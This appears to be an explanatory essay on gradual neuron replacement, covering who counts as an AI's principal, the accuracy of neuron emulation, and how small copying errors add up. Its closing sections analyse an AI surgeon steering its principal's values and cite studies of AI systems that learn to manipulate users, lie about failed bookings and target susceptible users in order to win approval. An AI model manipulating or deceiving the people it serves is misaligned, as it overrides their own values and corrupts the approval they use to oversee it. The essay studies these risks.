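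The AI could not tell whether Ana still had experiences, since she would report her usual pleasures and pains either way. If it followed her orders about money but ignored her complaints of pain, and the biological theory was false, it would leave a suffering woman without help. If it treated pain she did not feel, it would usually waste only a little money. It should therefore normally give her the benefit of the doubt, both as someone whose orders it follows and as someone who can suffer. The choice is harder when a living person needs the same money or medicine.

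### What "this human" means to an AI

An AI may hold a goal such as "do what Dave wants" as part of a model of the world in which Dave is a living human being. Replacing his neurons could create a case that the model does not cover. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) studies a general version of this problem. If an agent's goals refer to things in its model of its environment, which De Blanc calls its ontology, and the agent then adopts a better model, the goals may no longer have a clear meaning. He calls this an ontological crisis.

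His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It understands temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can now predict the world better, but it no longer knows which outcomes to aim for.

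De Blanc's solution is to translate new states into old ones. Let U(t) be the value that the agent gives to state t in its old model. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability φ(t|s) that s corresponds to the old state t. The value of the new state is then the average

U′(s) = Σ φ(t|s) U(t),

taken over all the old states t.

To find φ, he looks for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model replace the other as accurately as possible. If the agent translates a state from one model into the other, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the first model gives. The two models should also give nearly the same predictions of what the agent will sense.

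He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and divided the middle square of the new corridor almost equally between the two old middle squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

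De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. The method would also have trouble with Chalmers's example of Dave, in which surgeons replace 1 percent of his brain each month for a hundred months. Since the method compares states by what they lead to and what the agent can sense, the answer would depend on the AI's sensors. An AI that knew Dave only through his messages would find no difference between the living Dave and an exact silicon version, and would keep serving him. An AI that also received his brain scans would find a large difference, but Dave's right to his house should not depend on whether his AI has access to a scanner.

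The averaging is also awkward. If Dave at month 50 counted as half "Dave" and half "not Dave" under φ, the AI would give his wishes half their former weight. That might make sense when the AI was dividing its time among several people, but not when it was making an all-or-nothing decision, such as whether to sell a house.

Dave's AI could have this problem without learning any new physics. It may always have known that silicon brains were possible but had a goal that didn't cover them. De Blanc also describes this version, in which an agent has a single model but values for only some of the model's states, and has to extend them to the rest. He leaves the problem unsolved and suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

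A designer could avoid the problem by defining the principal through the AI's inputs, for example as whoever logs in with Dave's password, but then a thief with the password would become the principal. An AI whose goals concerned only the login might also arrange to receive the right signals, whatever happened to Dave. De Blanc considers a similar approach, in which an agent's goals concern only the signals it receives, and rejects it because the signals are only a proxy for what the designers want.

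### Three rules applied to Dave

Suppose Dave's AI started working for him before the first operation, and its designers are choosing among three rules for whom it should keep obeying. The first rule requires the same living human organism, the second an unbroken functional process in the brain, and the third a person whom Dave himself and the people around him accept as Dave.

| Month | Same living organism | Unbroken functional process | Dave and others accept him as Dave |
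|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Yes | Yes, if his brain keeps working during surgery | Yes |
| 50 | Yes, unless the brainstem has gone | Yes, on the same condition | Probably |
| 100 | Disputed | Yes, on the same condition | He does; others may not |

Under the organism rule, Dave's authority over the AI depends on the order in which the surgeons replace parts of his brain, because it becomes doubtful whether he is still a living animal once his brainstem is artificial. This doubt arises within months if they replace the brainstem first. If they replace it last, the AI can obey Dave without this doubt for about eight years. The order makes no difference under the other two rules.

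The process rule can fail much earlier. If the surgeons cool Dave's brain until its activity stops, as happened to the drowned patients whom doctors later revived, the process stops at month 1. Dave would lose control of his accounts with 99 percent of his original brain intact. The designers could avoid this by requiring only that the brain keep its capacity to work, but a carefully preserved brain might meet that requirement too.

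The acceptance rule has trouble with copies. Suppose that at month 100 technicians also scan Dave and build a duplicate from the record. The duplicate fails the organism rule, and it fails the process rule because its brain starts up from a recording. But the duplicate sincerely believes he is Dave, and some of Dave's friends may agree, so under the acceptance rule the AI could have two principals giving contradictory orders about the same house.

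If the AI wrongly refuses to obey Dave at month 100, it takes away his control over his own life and makes him prove that he still exists. If it wrongly obeys, a different person spends Dave's money after his death, though that person has all of Dave's plans and is probably who Dave expected to become. The first mistake seems worse in most cases, which favours the process rule with an allowance for interruptions. Someone who is sure that people are organisms will weigh these mistakes differently.

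Dave could choose the rule himself at month 0, but he might want to change it at month 50. He is entitled to change it if he is still Dave, but otherwise a stranger would be rewriting Dave's instructions. Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient who signed an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment later develops severe dementia. Shoemaker mentions the reply that the directive no longer applies because the patient is not the person who signed it. Dave's case is easier in one respect, because at month 50 he can still explain why he has changed his mind.

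### What philosophers and families say

Whether others would accept Dave is partly an empirical question, and surveys of professional philosophers give some idea of the disagreement. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) describes two surveys that Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. Both asked about the teletransporter, which rebuilds people from new matter, and the 2020 survey also asked about mind uploading, which it described as "brain replaced by digital emulation". The 2020 figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer.

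| Question | Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 931 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020 | 1,575 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% |
| Mind uploading, 2020 | 1,016 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% |

The table does not show that philosophers became more pessimistic about teletransportation. The 2009 survey covered 99 mostly prominent departments, while the 2020 survey covered a much wider group. The 2009 figures also include people who skipped the question or did not know the topic, while the 2020 figures exclude them.

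Philosophers were more likely to regard uploading as death than teletransportation. They may think that changing to a different kind of material matters more than changing to new matter of the same kind, or they may doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious. In the same survey, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27 percent rejected it or leaned against it. The uploading question also did not specify whether the replacement was gradual, so some of those who answered "death" might think that Dave survives.

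The respondents may not be typical either. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, and only 1,785 completed the survey. About a sixth of those 1,785 were assigned the uploading question, and most of the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions.

Experiments suggest that Dave's friends and relatives will judge whether he is the same person mainly by his character. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked 248 people with a relative who had a degenerative brain disease whether the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character affected the answers most, and memory loss had no measurable effect. If Dave's circuits are exact, his character will not change, so his friends and relatives will probably still see him as the same person.

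Kevin Tobia's *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) describes experiments in which people read about a man whose character changed after a brain injury. They were more inclined to say he was no longer the same person if he had changed from kind to cruel than if he had changed from cruel to kind. A family might therefore still recognize an upload who had become a little nicer, but not one who had become nastier by the same amount. If an AI relied on the family to judge whether the upload was still the same person, their answer would partly reflect how much they liked the change.

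Opinion directly affects recognition, because recognition consists of what people accept. If most judges think uploading is death, the person who wakes up will have trouble selling Ana's house. If they come to agree with Chalmers's prediction that gradual uploading will seem normal, that trouble will go away. But a change of opinion could not bring back a patient who had died on the operating table. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. If Parfit is right, opinion matters slightly more, since people may have to decide whether to go on using the name "Ana" for someone who has kept only part of her mind, though their decision would not change how much of it was left.

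## How closely a brain part can be copied and how small errors add up

If every chip in Dave's head did exactly what the old tissue did, Dave would behave just as he would have without the surgery, and neither he nor his AI would have to worry about a functional change. Thought experiments about gradual uploading usually assume such exact copies. Wiley and Koene, for example, expressly exclude flawed copies from their argument. Engineers can't, because they have to learn what a piece of brain does by observing it for a limited time, build a part that does nearly the same, and decide how much error to accept. A patient would end up with a hundred or more of these approximate parts.

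### Copying a single neuron

In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) tried to make a silicon circuit behave like one particular living cell. They injected a varying current into rat neurons and recorded the voltage. They used a little under a second of each recording to set the circuit's parameters, then predicted how the cell would respond to other currents. The predicted and recorded voltages were in 94 to 97 percent agreement.

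The timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal each other, agreed much less well. On a measure of how often the model and the cell spiked together, a neuron from the hippocampus scored 29 percent in one test and 43 percent in another. A neuron from the brainstem that helps control breathing scored 71 and 56 percent. Neighbouring cells respond mainly to spikes, so the voltage score makes the model look more accurate than it is. A neuron spends most of its time between spikes, and a model can miss a spike altogether and still be right about the voltage nearly all the time.

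Some of this mismatch may be harmless. Abu-Hassan and colleagues point out that a living neuron does not repeat its own spike times exactly when it receives the same steady current twice, so nobody should expect a chip to match them perfectly. Their other findings are more worrying for a patient. The largest errors for the breathing neuron came when the current pushed its voltage down harder than any current in the recording used for fitting. The model also treats the cell as a single compartment and leaves out the active behaviour of its dendrites, the branches where most signals arrive in a working brain.

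Software models have come closer, though the neuron they copy is often itself a simulation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a compact program that reproduces the spikes of a simulated cortical neuron to the millisecond, using a few thousand adjustable numbers where earlier networks needed millions. Human neurons seem harder to imitate than rat neurons. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size predict simulated human neurons less accurately, partly because human dendrites are larger and branch more. Both projects copied simulations, so their accuracy scores do not measure how well those simulations match real neurons.

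Schofield, Ghafourpour and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology*, worked with detailed simulations of two human neurons, one fast-spiking and one slower. To make such a simulation, researchers use an evolutionary search that adjusts the simulated cell's ion channels over 250 generations to make its output resemble recordings of the real cell. Many different settings fit these limited recordings about equally well, so the researchers keep a whole set of them.

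These settings can produce very different firing. At an input of 0.02 nanoamps, close to the point where the fast-spiking cell starts to fire, some versions fire and others stay silent. At 0.28 nanoamps, some versions of the slower cell keep firing while others almost stop. A surgeon choosing one version for a chip could pick one that fits the recordings well but fires differently from the real cell when the input is unusually weak or strong.

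Schofield and colleagues trained a program to generate the whole range of responses, both firing and silent. For the fast-spiking cell, the program's average error on each measured feature was at most about a quarter of the standard deviation of the simulated values. The program's responses also looked much like recordings from real human cells.

The program could not go into a chip as it is, because it takes in the entire input before it produces any of the response, whereas a replacement neuron has to respond before it knows what comes next. Also, much of the variety it reproduces comes from uncertainty about which settings are right for the cell, not from the cell's own variation from moment to moment. A chip that drew its responses from that range would behave like a different possible version of the neuron each time.

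A replacement may not need so much detail. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested a very simple model that captures how a neuron depends on each of its inputs separately and assumes nothing about how inputs combine. The model explained most of the variability in neurons' activity across several brain regions and species. Lynn also infers that the brain's code is highly redundant and robust to perturbations, so small faults in a few cells might make no difference to what a person thinks or does. This is one of the better reasons for optimism about imperfect chips. It applies less well if every chip is slightly wrong in the same way, because redundancy protects against faults in a few parts.

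A part can also resemble neurons in general without resembling any particular one. Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, built an artificial neuron from a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past. By adjusting the voltage, temperature and surrounding circuit, they made the same kind of device spike with the irregularity typical of neurons in three areas of monkey cortex. But if one of Ana's neurons helps her recognise her daughter's face, its replacement has to fire when she sees that face, not just fire with the right degree of irregularity.

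### Joining artificial parts to living tissue

A replacement also has to exchange signals with the tissue around it. Researchers have connected artificial neurons to living tissue on a small scale for decades. *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, a review of such hybrid circuits, describes how Le Masson and colleagues coupled living cells from the brain's visual relay station to model neurons to rebuild a circuit linking the thalamus and the cortex. The rebuilt circuit could cut the cortex off from sensory input, much as happens in sleep. In *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord*, a chip generated an alternating rhythm and stimulated two sites in a spinal cord removed from a newborn rat. The cord responded with the left-right pattern of walking.

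These experiments show that living cells will respond to an artificial partner in an organised way. But a walking rhythm is simple to supply, and the researchers did not have to reproduce that particular rat's rhythm.

The first of Dave's monthly operations would involve something like 860 million neurons, and connecting larger numbers of neurons to an artificial network runs into a practical problem. *Manipulation of neuronal activity by an artificial spiking neural network* reports an experiment that linked single cortical neurons in awake monkeys to an artificial network, which detected their spikes and stimulated them in return. The system worked less well as more neurons were connected, because the electrical stimulation masked the spikes the network needed to detect. The paper discusses ways around this.

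The closest medicine has come to replacing part of human memory is a device that assists the hippocampus. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in that region. They trained a model to predict the firing of one group of a patient's hippocampal cells from the firing of another. They then stimulated the first group with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at an image to remember. Performance on the short-term memory task improved by 37 percent.

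The model used each patient's own firing patterns, as gradual uploading would require. However, the patients kept their hippocampus, and the device helped tissue that was still working, so we don't know whether the model could have done the job alone. Improving memory is also different from preserving it, because even a welcome improvement is a change.

### Copying whole brains

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the effort to copy entire nervous systems. It distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary does not mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation would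 either have the memory or report that it was missing.

The difference matters for gradual replacement because a surgeon can only compare a part with the tissue in situations that arise while the surgeon is watching. If the part produces the right outputs in a different way from the tissue, it may produce the wrong ones in a situation that first arises two years later, such as a bereavement or a serious temptation.

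The table gives the state of the work in September 2025, from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Activity recorded from single neurons | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete nervous systems | About half of the neurons | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict responses in circuits for feeding and grooming |
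| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce particular circuits, such as one for eye movement |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Up to about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain | Simulate pieces of cortex as a proof of concept |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | Very small samples from patients | Run at close to human scale, with much simplified biology |

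Even in the worm, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. Recordings are also seldom enough to determine a model's parameters, because different parameters can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers have to stimulate or silence particular cells and see what changes. Current methods of mapping the wiring would be of little use to a patient whose neurons are being gradually replaced, because they require dead, sliced tissue. Moravec's surgeon would need information about both activity and wiring from a living brain.

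Zanichelli and colleagues add that the field has no standard way to judge whether an emulation is good, and that nobody knows which biological details a faithful one needs. They do not address whether a copy would preserve someone's personality. For the worm and the fly, researchers can at least check feeding, grooming and movement. To judge an emulation of Ana, they would have to check traits such as her sense of humour and how she treats people who annoy her.

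### Replacing cortex with living grafts

The most direct attempt at stepwise brain replacement uses living cells. It tests whether a brain can keep its functions while its tissue changes, though it would not count as gradual uploading because the new parts are biological. MIT Technology Review's *This researcher wants to replace your brain, little by little* profiles Jean Hébert, a biologist who wants to defeat ageing by gradually adding young tissue to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks a slow enough procedure would let memories and the sense of self move into other tissue before surgeons removed the part that held them.

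Part of Hébert's evidence is a man whose benign brain tumour grew to the size of an orange. It grew so slowly that other regions apparently took over from the ones it displaced, and the man's speech and behaviour never seemed to change, even after surgeons removed the tumour. But he might have lost many memories without anyone around him noticing. Hébert's other evidence is that young neurons can survive and make connections when surgeons transplant them into adult brains. Rusty Gage, a pioneer of neural transplants, told MIT Technology Review that survival is not the problem, and that Hébert still has to show that a graft can take over the work of the tissue it replaces.

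Hébert now has the chance to find out. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, or ARPA-H, hired him to run a programme on repairing the neocortex. Its call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Functional Repair of Neocortical Tissue (FRONT)* (2025), concedes that no cortical graft has yet been shown to supply useful information to the brain around it. The programme sets these targets, among others:

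| What researchers measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Mix, density and layering of cells in the tissue before grafting | Within 10% of natural tissue |
| Electrical connections within the graft and with the host brain | More than 70% of natural |
| Functional features, such as responses to things seen | More than 50% of natural |
| An animal's accuracy on a task it had learned before the damage | More than 70% regained after retraining |

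To test whether the animal's performance depends on the graft, the programme's researchers will also temporarily silence more than half of the graft's neurons and see whether the animal gets worse at the task. A decline would rule out the possibility that the rest of the brain had learned to do the task without the damaged area.

ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team* announces that a team led by the company Sophrosyne Biosciences has since been chosen for the five-year programme. The team will start with strokes that damage the motor cortex, according to ARPA-H's *Beyond Supportive Therapy*. Regaining 70 percent of a skill would be wonderful for a patient who has lost the use of an arm, but being left with 70 percent would be a serious loss for a healthy person who gave up working cortex.

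A chip is supposed to arrive with the old tissue's responses already in it, while a graft arrives untrained and has to learn them. Relearning may work well for movement, because if you reach for a cup and miss, you can see the error and try again. Ana gets no such feedback if she forgets what her father told her the night before he died, so a new piece of cortex can't relearn it unless the memory has already moved elsewhere in her brain.

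### How small errors add up

None of this work comes near replacing a person's brain, but suppose engineers eventually made parts so accurate that each replacement changed a trait too little to notice. Drift is the total change from the original person over many such replacements. Its size depends on whether the errors tend to change the trait in the same direction.

Take one trait, such as patience, and measure it in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much people differ from one another. Suppose each replacement shifts it by an amount e, and that there are n replacements. If every shift is in the same direction, they simply add:

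total drift = e × n

If each shift is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, many of them cancel. To find what is left, square the total. This gives n terms of size e², one for each step, plus a product for every pair of different steps. Each of those products is as likely to be positive as negative, so on average they contribute nothing. The average squared total is therefore n × e², and its square root gives the typical size of the drift:

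typical drift = e × √n

Suppose Dave has 100 replacements, and each shifts his patience by 0.05 standard deviations. If the errors are random, he typically ends up about 0.5 standard deviations from where he started. If they all point the same way, he ends up 5 away. For height, where a standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, each replacement would change him by 3.5 millimetres, and the total change would typically be about 3.5 centimetres with random errors, or 35 centimetres if they all pointed the same way. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured how much an error in the firing of artificial neurons would shift anyone's patience.

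Real errors would probably be a mixture of random error and consistent bias. Suppose each step has a random error of about 0.05 and a bias of 0.01 that always points the same way. After 25 steps, each has contributed about 0.25. After 100 steps, the bias has contributed 1.0 and the random errors only about 0.5. Over a long procedure, a small shared bias can therefore matter more than much larger random errors.

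The parts would probably share some bias, because they would presumably come from the same designers. In the work by Schofield and colleagues, the program spaced the fast-spiking cell's spikes too uniformly at one level of input. If a manufacturer used that program for every such cell in the brain, millions of chips would have the same fault. The chips could also share a flaw in how they handled strong inhibition.

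The calculation assumes that the brain does nothing to counteract the shifts, which may be too pessimistic. If the brain reversed a tenth of the accumulated drift at every step, and each step added an error of 0.05 in the same direction, the drift would level off at about 0.5, where each correction cancels the new error. Such correction is plausible for skills, because people can learn from the consequences of their mistakes, but less plausible for values. If Dave comes to care slightly less about his brother, he may never encounter anything that reverses the change.

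Changes in the brain could also add to the errors. Tissue copied at month 50 would have spent 49 months adapting to the chips already in place, so even a perfect copy would preserve those adaptations. Chips that could not learn would match the neurons they replaced on the day of the operation but become less accurate over time, because the living neurons would have kept changing.

### Comparing with last month or with the beginning

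Suppose Dave's doctors measure his patience with a test that can detect any shift larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They could compare each month's result with the previous month's, or they could run a baseline check, which compares each result with one recorded before the first replacement.

| Replacements so far | Change since the previous month | Typical drift, random errors | Drift, errors all in one direction |
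|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 5.00 |

The monthly comparison never raises an alarm, because each replacement adds an error of only 0.05 and the limit is 0.2. Dave could become a completely different person and still pass all one hundred tests. If the errors all point the same way, the baseline check catches the problem at the fifth replacement, when the drift reaches 0.25 and 95 percent of his brain is still original tissue. If the errors are random, the timing is less predictable. The typical drift passes 0.2 after the sixteenth replacement, and about two in three patients would be over the limit after the last one.

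A baseline check takes hardly any extra work, since the doctors only have to keep the first set of results. Making the monthly comparison sensitive enough would take much more. If random noise limits the test to detecting shifts above 0.2, the doctors can reduce the noise by repeating the test and averaging the results. But detecting shifts of 0.05 would take 16 times as many measurements every month, and Dave would start to remember the questions.

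The screen and the pushbutton in Moravec's operation both compare a simulated layer only with the tissue it is about to replace. All the earlier simulations stay connected whether or not the patient is pressing the button. The patient can therefore test whether the fortieth layer makes a noticeable difference to a brain that already has 39 artificial layers, but can't use the button to feel what it was like to have no artificial layers.

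Baseline checks can only detect changes in what somebody thought to record. If the doctors test patience, memory and arithmetic before the first operation, those tests will not show at month 60 that Dave no longer enjoys music. Adding more tests helps, but if each has a small chance of a false alarm, a large set repeated every month will produce frequent false alarms, and the doctors may start to ignore them.

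### Judging with the brain that is changing

Dave knows things about himself that no test covers, but he may be unable to recognise a change in his own character, because he has to judge with the brain that the surgeons are replacing. This problem is separate from the doubts about whether he could report a loss of experience.

Suppose Dave rates his patience at seven out of ten before the first operation. Over the next few years he becomes much less patient, but he still gives himself a seven because his idea of how patient a reasonable person should be has fallen by the same amount. He may have answered honestly and thought hard about it, yet still missed the change. His memory won't necessarily help, because the changed brain also recalls and interprets how he used to behave. An outburst that would once have embarrassed him for a week might now seem to him like standing up for himself.

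For the same reason, Moravec's button becomes less useful as the operation goes on. Early on, the patient uses mostly original tissue to judge whether a simulated layer feels right. When the surgeon reaches the regions used for that judgment, pressing the button also switches what the patient is judging with. If the simulation makes the patient slightly less critical than the original tissue did, the patient will be more likely to approve it. Once those regions are artificial, the patient depends on them to judge every later layer.

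The surgeons could replace those regions last, so that the person would keep making judgments with the original tissue for longer. This seems a sensible precaution if judgment is concentrated in a few areas. But those areas would be working with perceptions and memories from parts that had already changed, and they would have had years to adapt to the changes. The surgeons would also have to replace them eventually.

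A better safeguard is evidence that the procedure cannot alter. Before the first operation, Dave could record how he would divide his money among his relatives, which promises he thinks it would be wrong to break, and what he would do in a few hundred difficult situations. He could also keep letters and let friends film how he reacts to losing at cards. Years later, he could answer the same questions again, and strangers who did not know which answers came first could judge how much the two sets differed. Strangers would be less likely than his family to overlook a change because they liked it.

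Such records can show that Dave's answers have changed, but not whether the change is a fault. Dave's own opinion may not settle this, because he forms it with the same brain that may be faulty. If he finds his old answers timid and foolish, he may have become wiser, or the chips may have made him reckless.

### Telling growth from error

People change without any surgery. As Wiley and Koene observe, a man of thirty has less in common with himself at ten than with himself at twenty, yet nobody thinks he has been dying. Over Dave's hundred months, which is more than eight years, he could marry, lose a parent, change his politics or get over his fear of flying. A baseline check at the end would detect these changes along with any errors in the chips.

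Very large drift would still stand out, because hardly anyone's patience changes by 5 standard deviations in eight years. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations would be much harder to interpret, because it could be the typical result of a hundred random copying errors or the effect of an ordinary life event, such as having children.

Doctors could compare patients with similar people who were still waiting for the operation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people on the waiting list become 0.1 standard deviations more patient over the period, while those who have the operation become 0.6 more patient. The procedure would then seem to add about 0.5 on average, which points to a shared bias. Random errors would make some people more patient and others less, so they would widen the spread of results without shifting the average. If ordinary changes had a spread of 0.4, adding independent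 random errors with a spread of 0.5 would increase the total to about 0.64, the square root of 0.4² + 0.5². With enough patients, researchers could detect that difference and tell the manufacturer that the chips needed work, but they still could not tell Dave how much of his own change came from the chips.

For an individual, pauses might be more informative. Dave could have operations in some months, chosen at random, and none in others. If his patience changed only in the months with operations, the chips would be the likely cause. But his brain might take months to adapt to each new part, so the effects of an operation could continue into the next pause. Brain surgery might also change him in ways unrelated to the quality of the parts, such as through fear or relief. And if each operation shifted him by only 0.05, the doctors would need many operations and pauses to see a pattern.

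Early alarms are easier to interpret than late ones, because Dave has had less time to change for ordinary reasons. A shift of 0.25 that would be unremarkable after eight years is suspicious after five uneventful months. Doctors therefore have good reason to check often at the beginning, and to start with a few replacements followed by a long wait.

The doctors could also be too strict. If they adjusted the chips whenever Dave's answers differed from his first set, they would remove the errors but also undo whatever he had learned since. He would finish the procedure with the opinions he had held eight years earlier, which would not have happened if he had kept his old brain.

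## Whether an AI doing the replacement could steer the person

Copying errors change Dave by accident, but an AI replacing his neurons would also have to make choices that affect who he becomes, and those choices could all push him the same way. The risk is greatest if the AI already works for Dave, because it would be altering the person whose instructions it follows. Researchers have published little on this case. The closest formal work concerns chatbots and recommender systems, so applying it to brain surgery is an inference. The figures in the surgical examples are invented.

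### Where the AI has a choice

More than one part will pass the test for almost any piece of tissue, as with the neurons that Schofield and colleagues modelled, so a surgeon would have to pick one. If each part shifts Dave's patience by 0.05 standard deviations in a random direction, 100 replacements will typically shift it by about 0.5 standard deviations in total. Suppose the AI instead makes two candidates each time and installs whichever leaves him more patient. At least one of the two will increase his patience three times in four, so about 75 of the installed parts will increase it and 25 will reduce it. The total shift is then about 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 standard deviations, although no part is less accurate than before.

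Deciding what counts as a fault can have the same effect. If Dave becomes irritable in month 30, a chip may be to blame, or he may have good reason to be annoyed. Suppose the AI installs parts without selection, but afterwards repairs only those that made him less patient. About 50 shifts toward more patience remain, which again add up to 2.5. The AI could defend every repair by pointing to a real error.

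The AI may also control the order and pace of the operations. If it early on replaces the regions Dave uses to judge his own character, he will assess most of the procedure with artificial parts. If it operates most often while he is going through a divorce, his friends will attribute any change in him to the divorce.

After month 100, Dave's whole brain is hardware that someone has to maintain. The surgeon had a hundred opportunities to change him, but maintenance software could adjust his settings every night without surgery, so his family would have no particular event to ask about.

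The choice of hardware might even determine whether Dave feels anything. If integrated information theory is right, an AI told to save money might end his experience by choosing an ordinary computer over physically connected chips. No functional test would reveal the loss, and neither would Dave's feedback to the AI, since he would go on giving the same praise.

### How serving Dave can reward changing him

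Rewarding an AI for keeping Dave satisfied may be enough to make it use this discretion badly, even if it doesn't dislike him or want power over him. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Designers usually treat a person's preferences as fixed and train the AI to satisfy them. The paper instead models the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects how they rate the AI's actions, as something those actions can change.

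In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate being shown them at −100. But seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. An AI that maximises the sum of his ratings as they come in will accept one bad rating to get many good ones later.

Dave's case could have the same structure. Suppose he is a demanding man who is writing a novel. The AI can install a faithful part, which leaves him as he is, or a placid part, which passes the same tests but makes him lose interest in the book and find almost everything good enough. Dave rates each year of his life out of ten, based on the preferences he has at the time.

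| Whose preferences | A year with the faithful part | A year with the placid part |
|---|---|---|
| Dave before the change | 7 | 2 |
| Dave after the placid part has changed him | 4 | 9 |

Dave prefers the faithful part at first, but he would prefer the placid one after it had changed him. Suppose that change takes a year, so he rates the first year by his old preferences. The AI's best choice over ten years then depends on how its designers score the options.

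| How the designers score the AI | Faithful part | Placid part |
|---|---|---|
| Dave's rating each year, by his preferences at the time | 70 | 2 + (9 × 9) = 83 |
| All ten years, by Dave's preferences at the end | 70 | 90 |
| All ten years, by Dave's preferences before the operation | 70 | 20 |

Two of these three reasonable-sounding rules reward the AI for changing him. Under the first rule, the faithful part leads by 21 to 20 after three years, but the placid part leads by 29 to 28 after four. Designers might therefore try scoring the AI only over short periods. Carroll and colleagues warn that this does not reliably work, because some harmful influence, such as clickbait, is rewarded immediately and does its damage later.

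Scoring by Dave's original preferences gives the right answer here, but it has two drawbacks. If he later changes his mind for good reasons, the AI will keep serving preferences he no longer has. The rule can also reward the AI for changing him. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and then keeps him in that life even though he hates it. An AI surgeon with access to Derek's brain could go beyond encouragement and change his brain directly.

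An AI can also influence what it learns about its principal's wishes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points and becoming a doctor is worth 1, because success as a banker is easier. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can secure the easier goal by asking the mother. An AI that asks Dave what he wants could likewise choose to ask before or after replacing a particular brain region.

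Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if what the AI learns depends only on facts outside its control. What Dave wanted before the first replacement is such a fact, because nothing the AI does later can change it. This is a good reason to record his wishes early, although doing so does not solve the problem of Dave legitimately changing his mind.

Training a language model to win users' approval can lead it to manipulate them, even if nobody intended this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage harmful behaviour and to lie about failed bookings when this earned better ratings. When only 2 percent of the users were open to such tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with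 the rest. An AI surgeon replacing a person's neurons would have only one user, and it could alter that person's brain to make them easier to please.

### Whether Dave's later approval settles it

If Dave says at month 100 that he is glad the AI changed him, that does not settle whether it should have, because the placid part produced his approval, which is the 9 in the table. A part that made him devoted to stamp collecting might have left him just as grateful. Carroll and colleagues say that judging everything by a person's final preferences gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence them.

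Even without neuron replacement, a person's approval is an unreliable check on whether an AI has steered them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which the AI model Claude might have distorted users' beliefs, values or actions in *Who's in Charge?*. They found severe potential for distortion in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". They could regret it because they still had the values that the messages misrepresented. If the AI had altered those values too, they might have had no regrets.

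We can't dismiss all later approval, though, because people often rightly endorse changes they did not foresee. A man who dreads becoming a father may find a year later that he loves it and would not go back. His daughter's birth helped change the preferences he now uses to judge it, but we wouldn't dismiss his approval for that reason.

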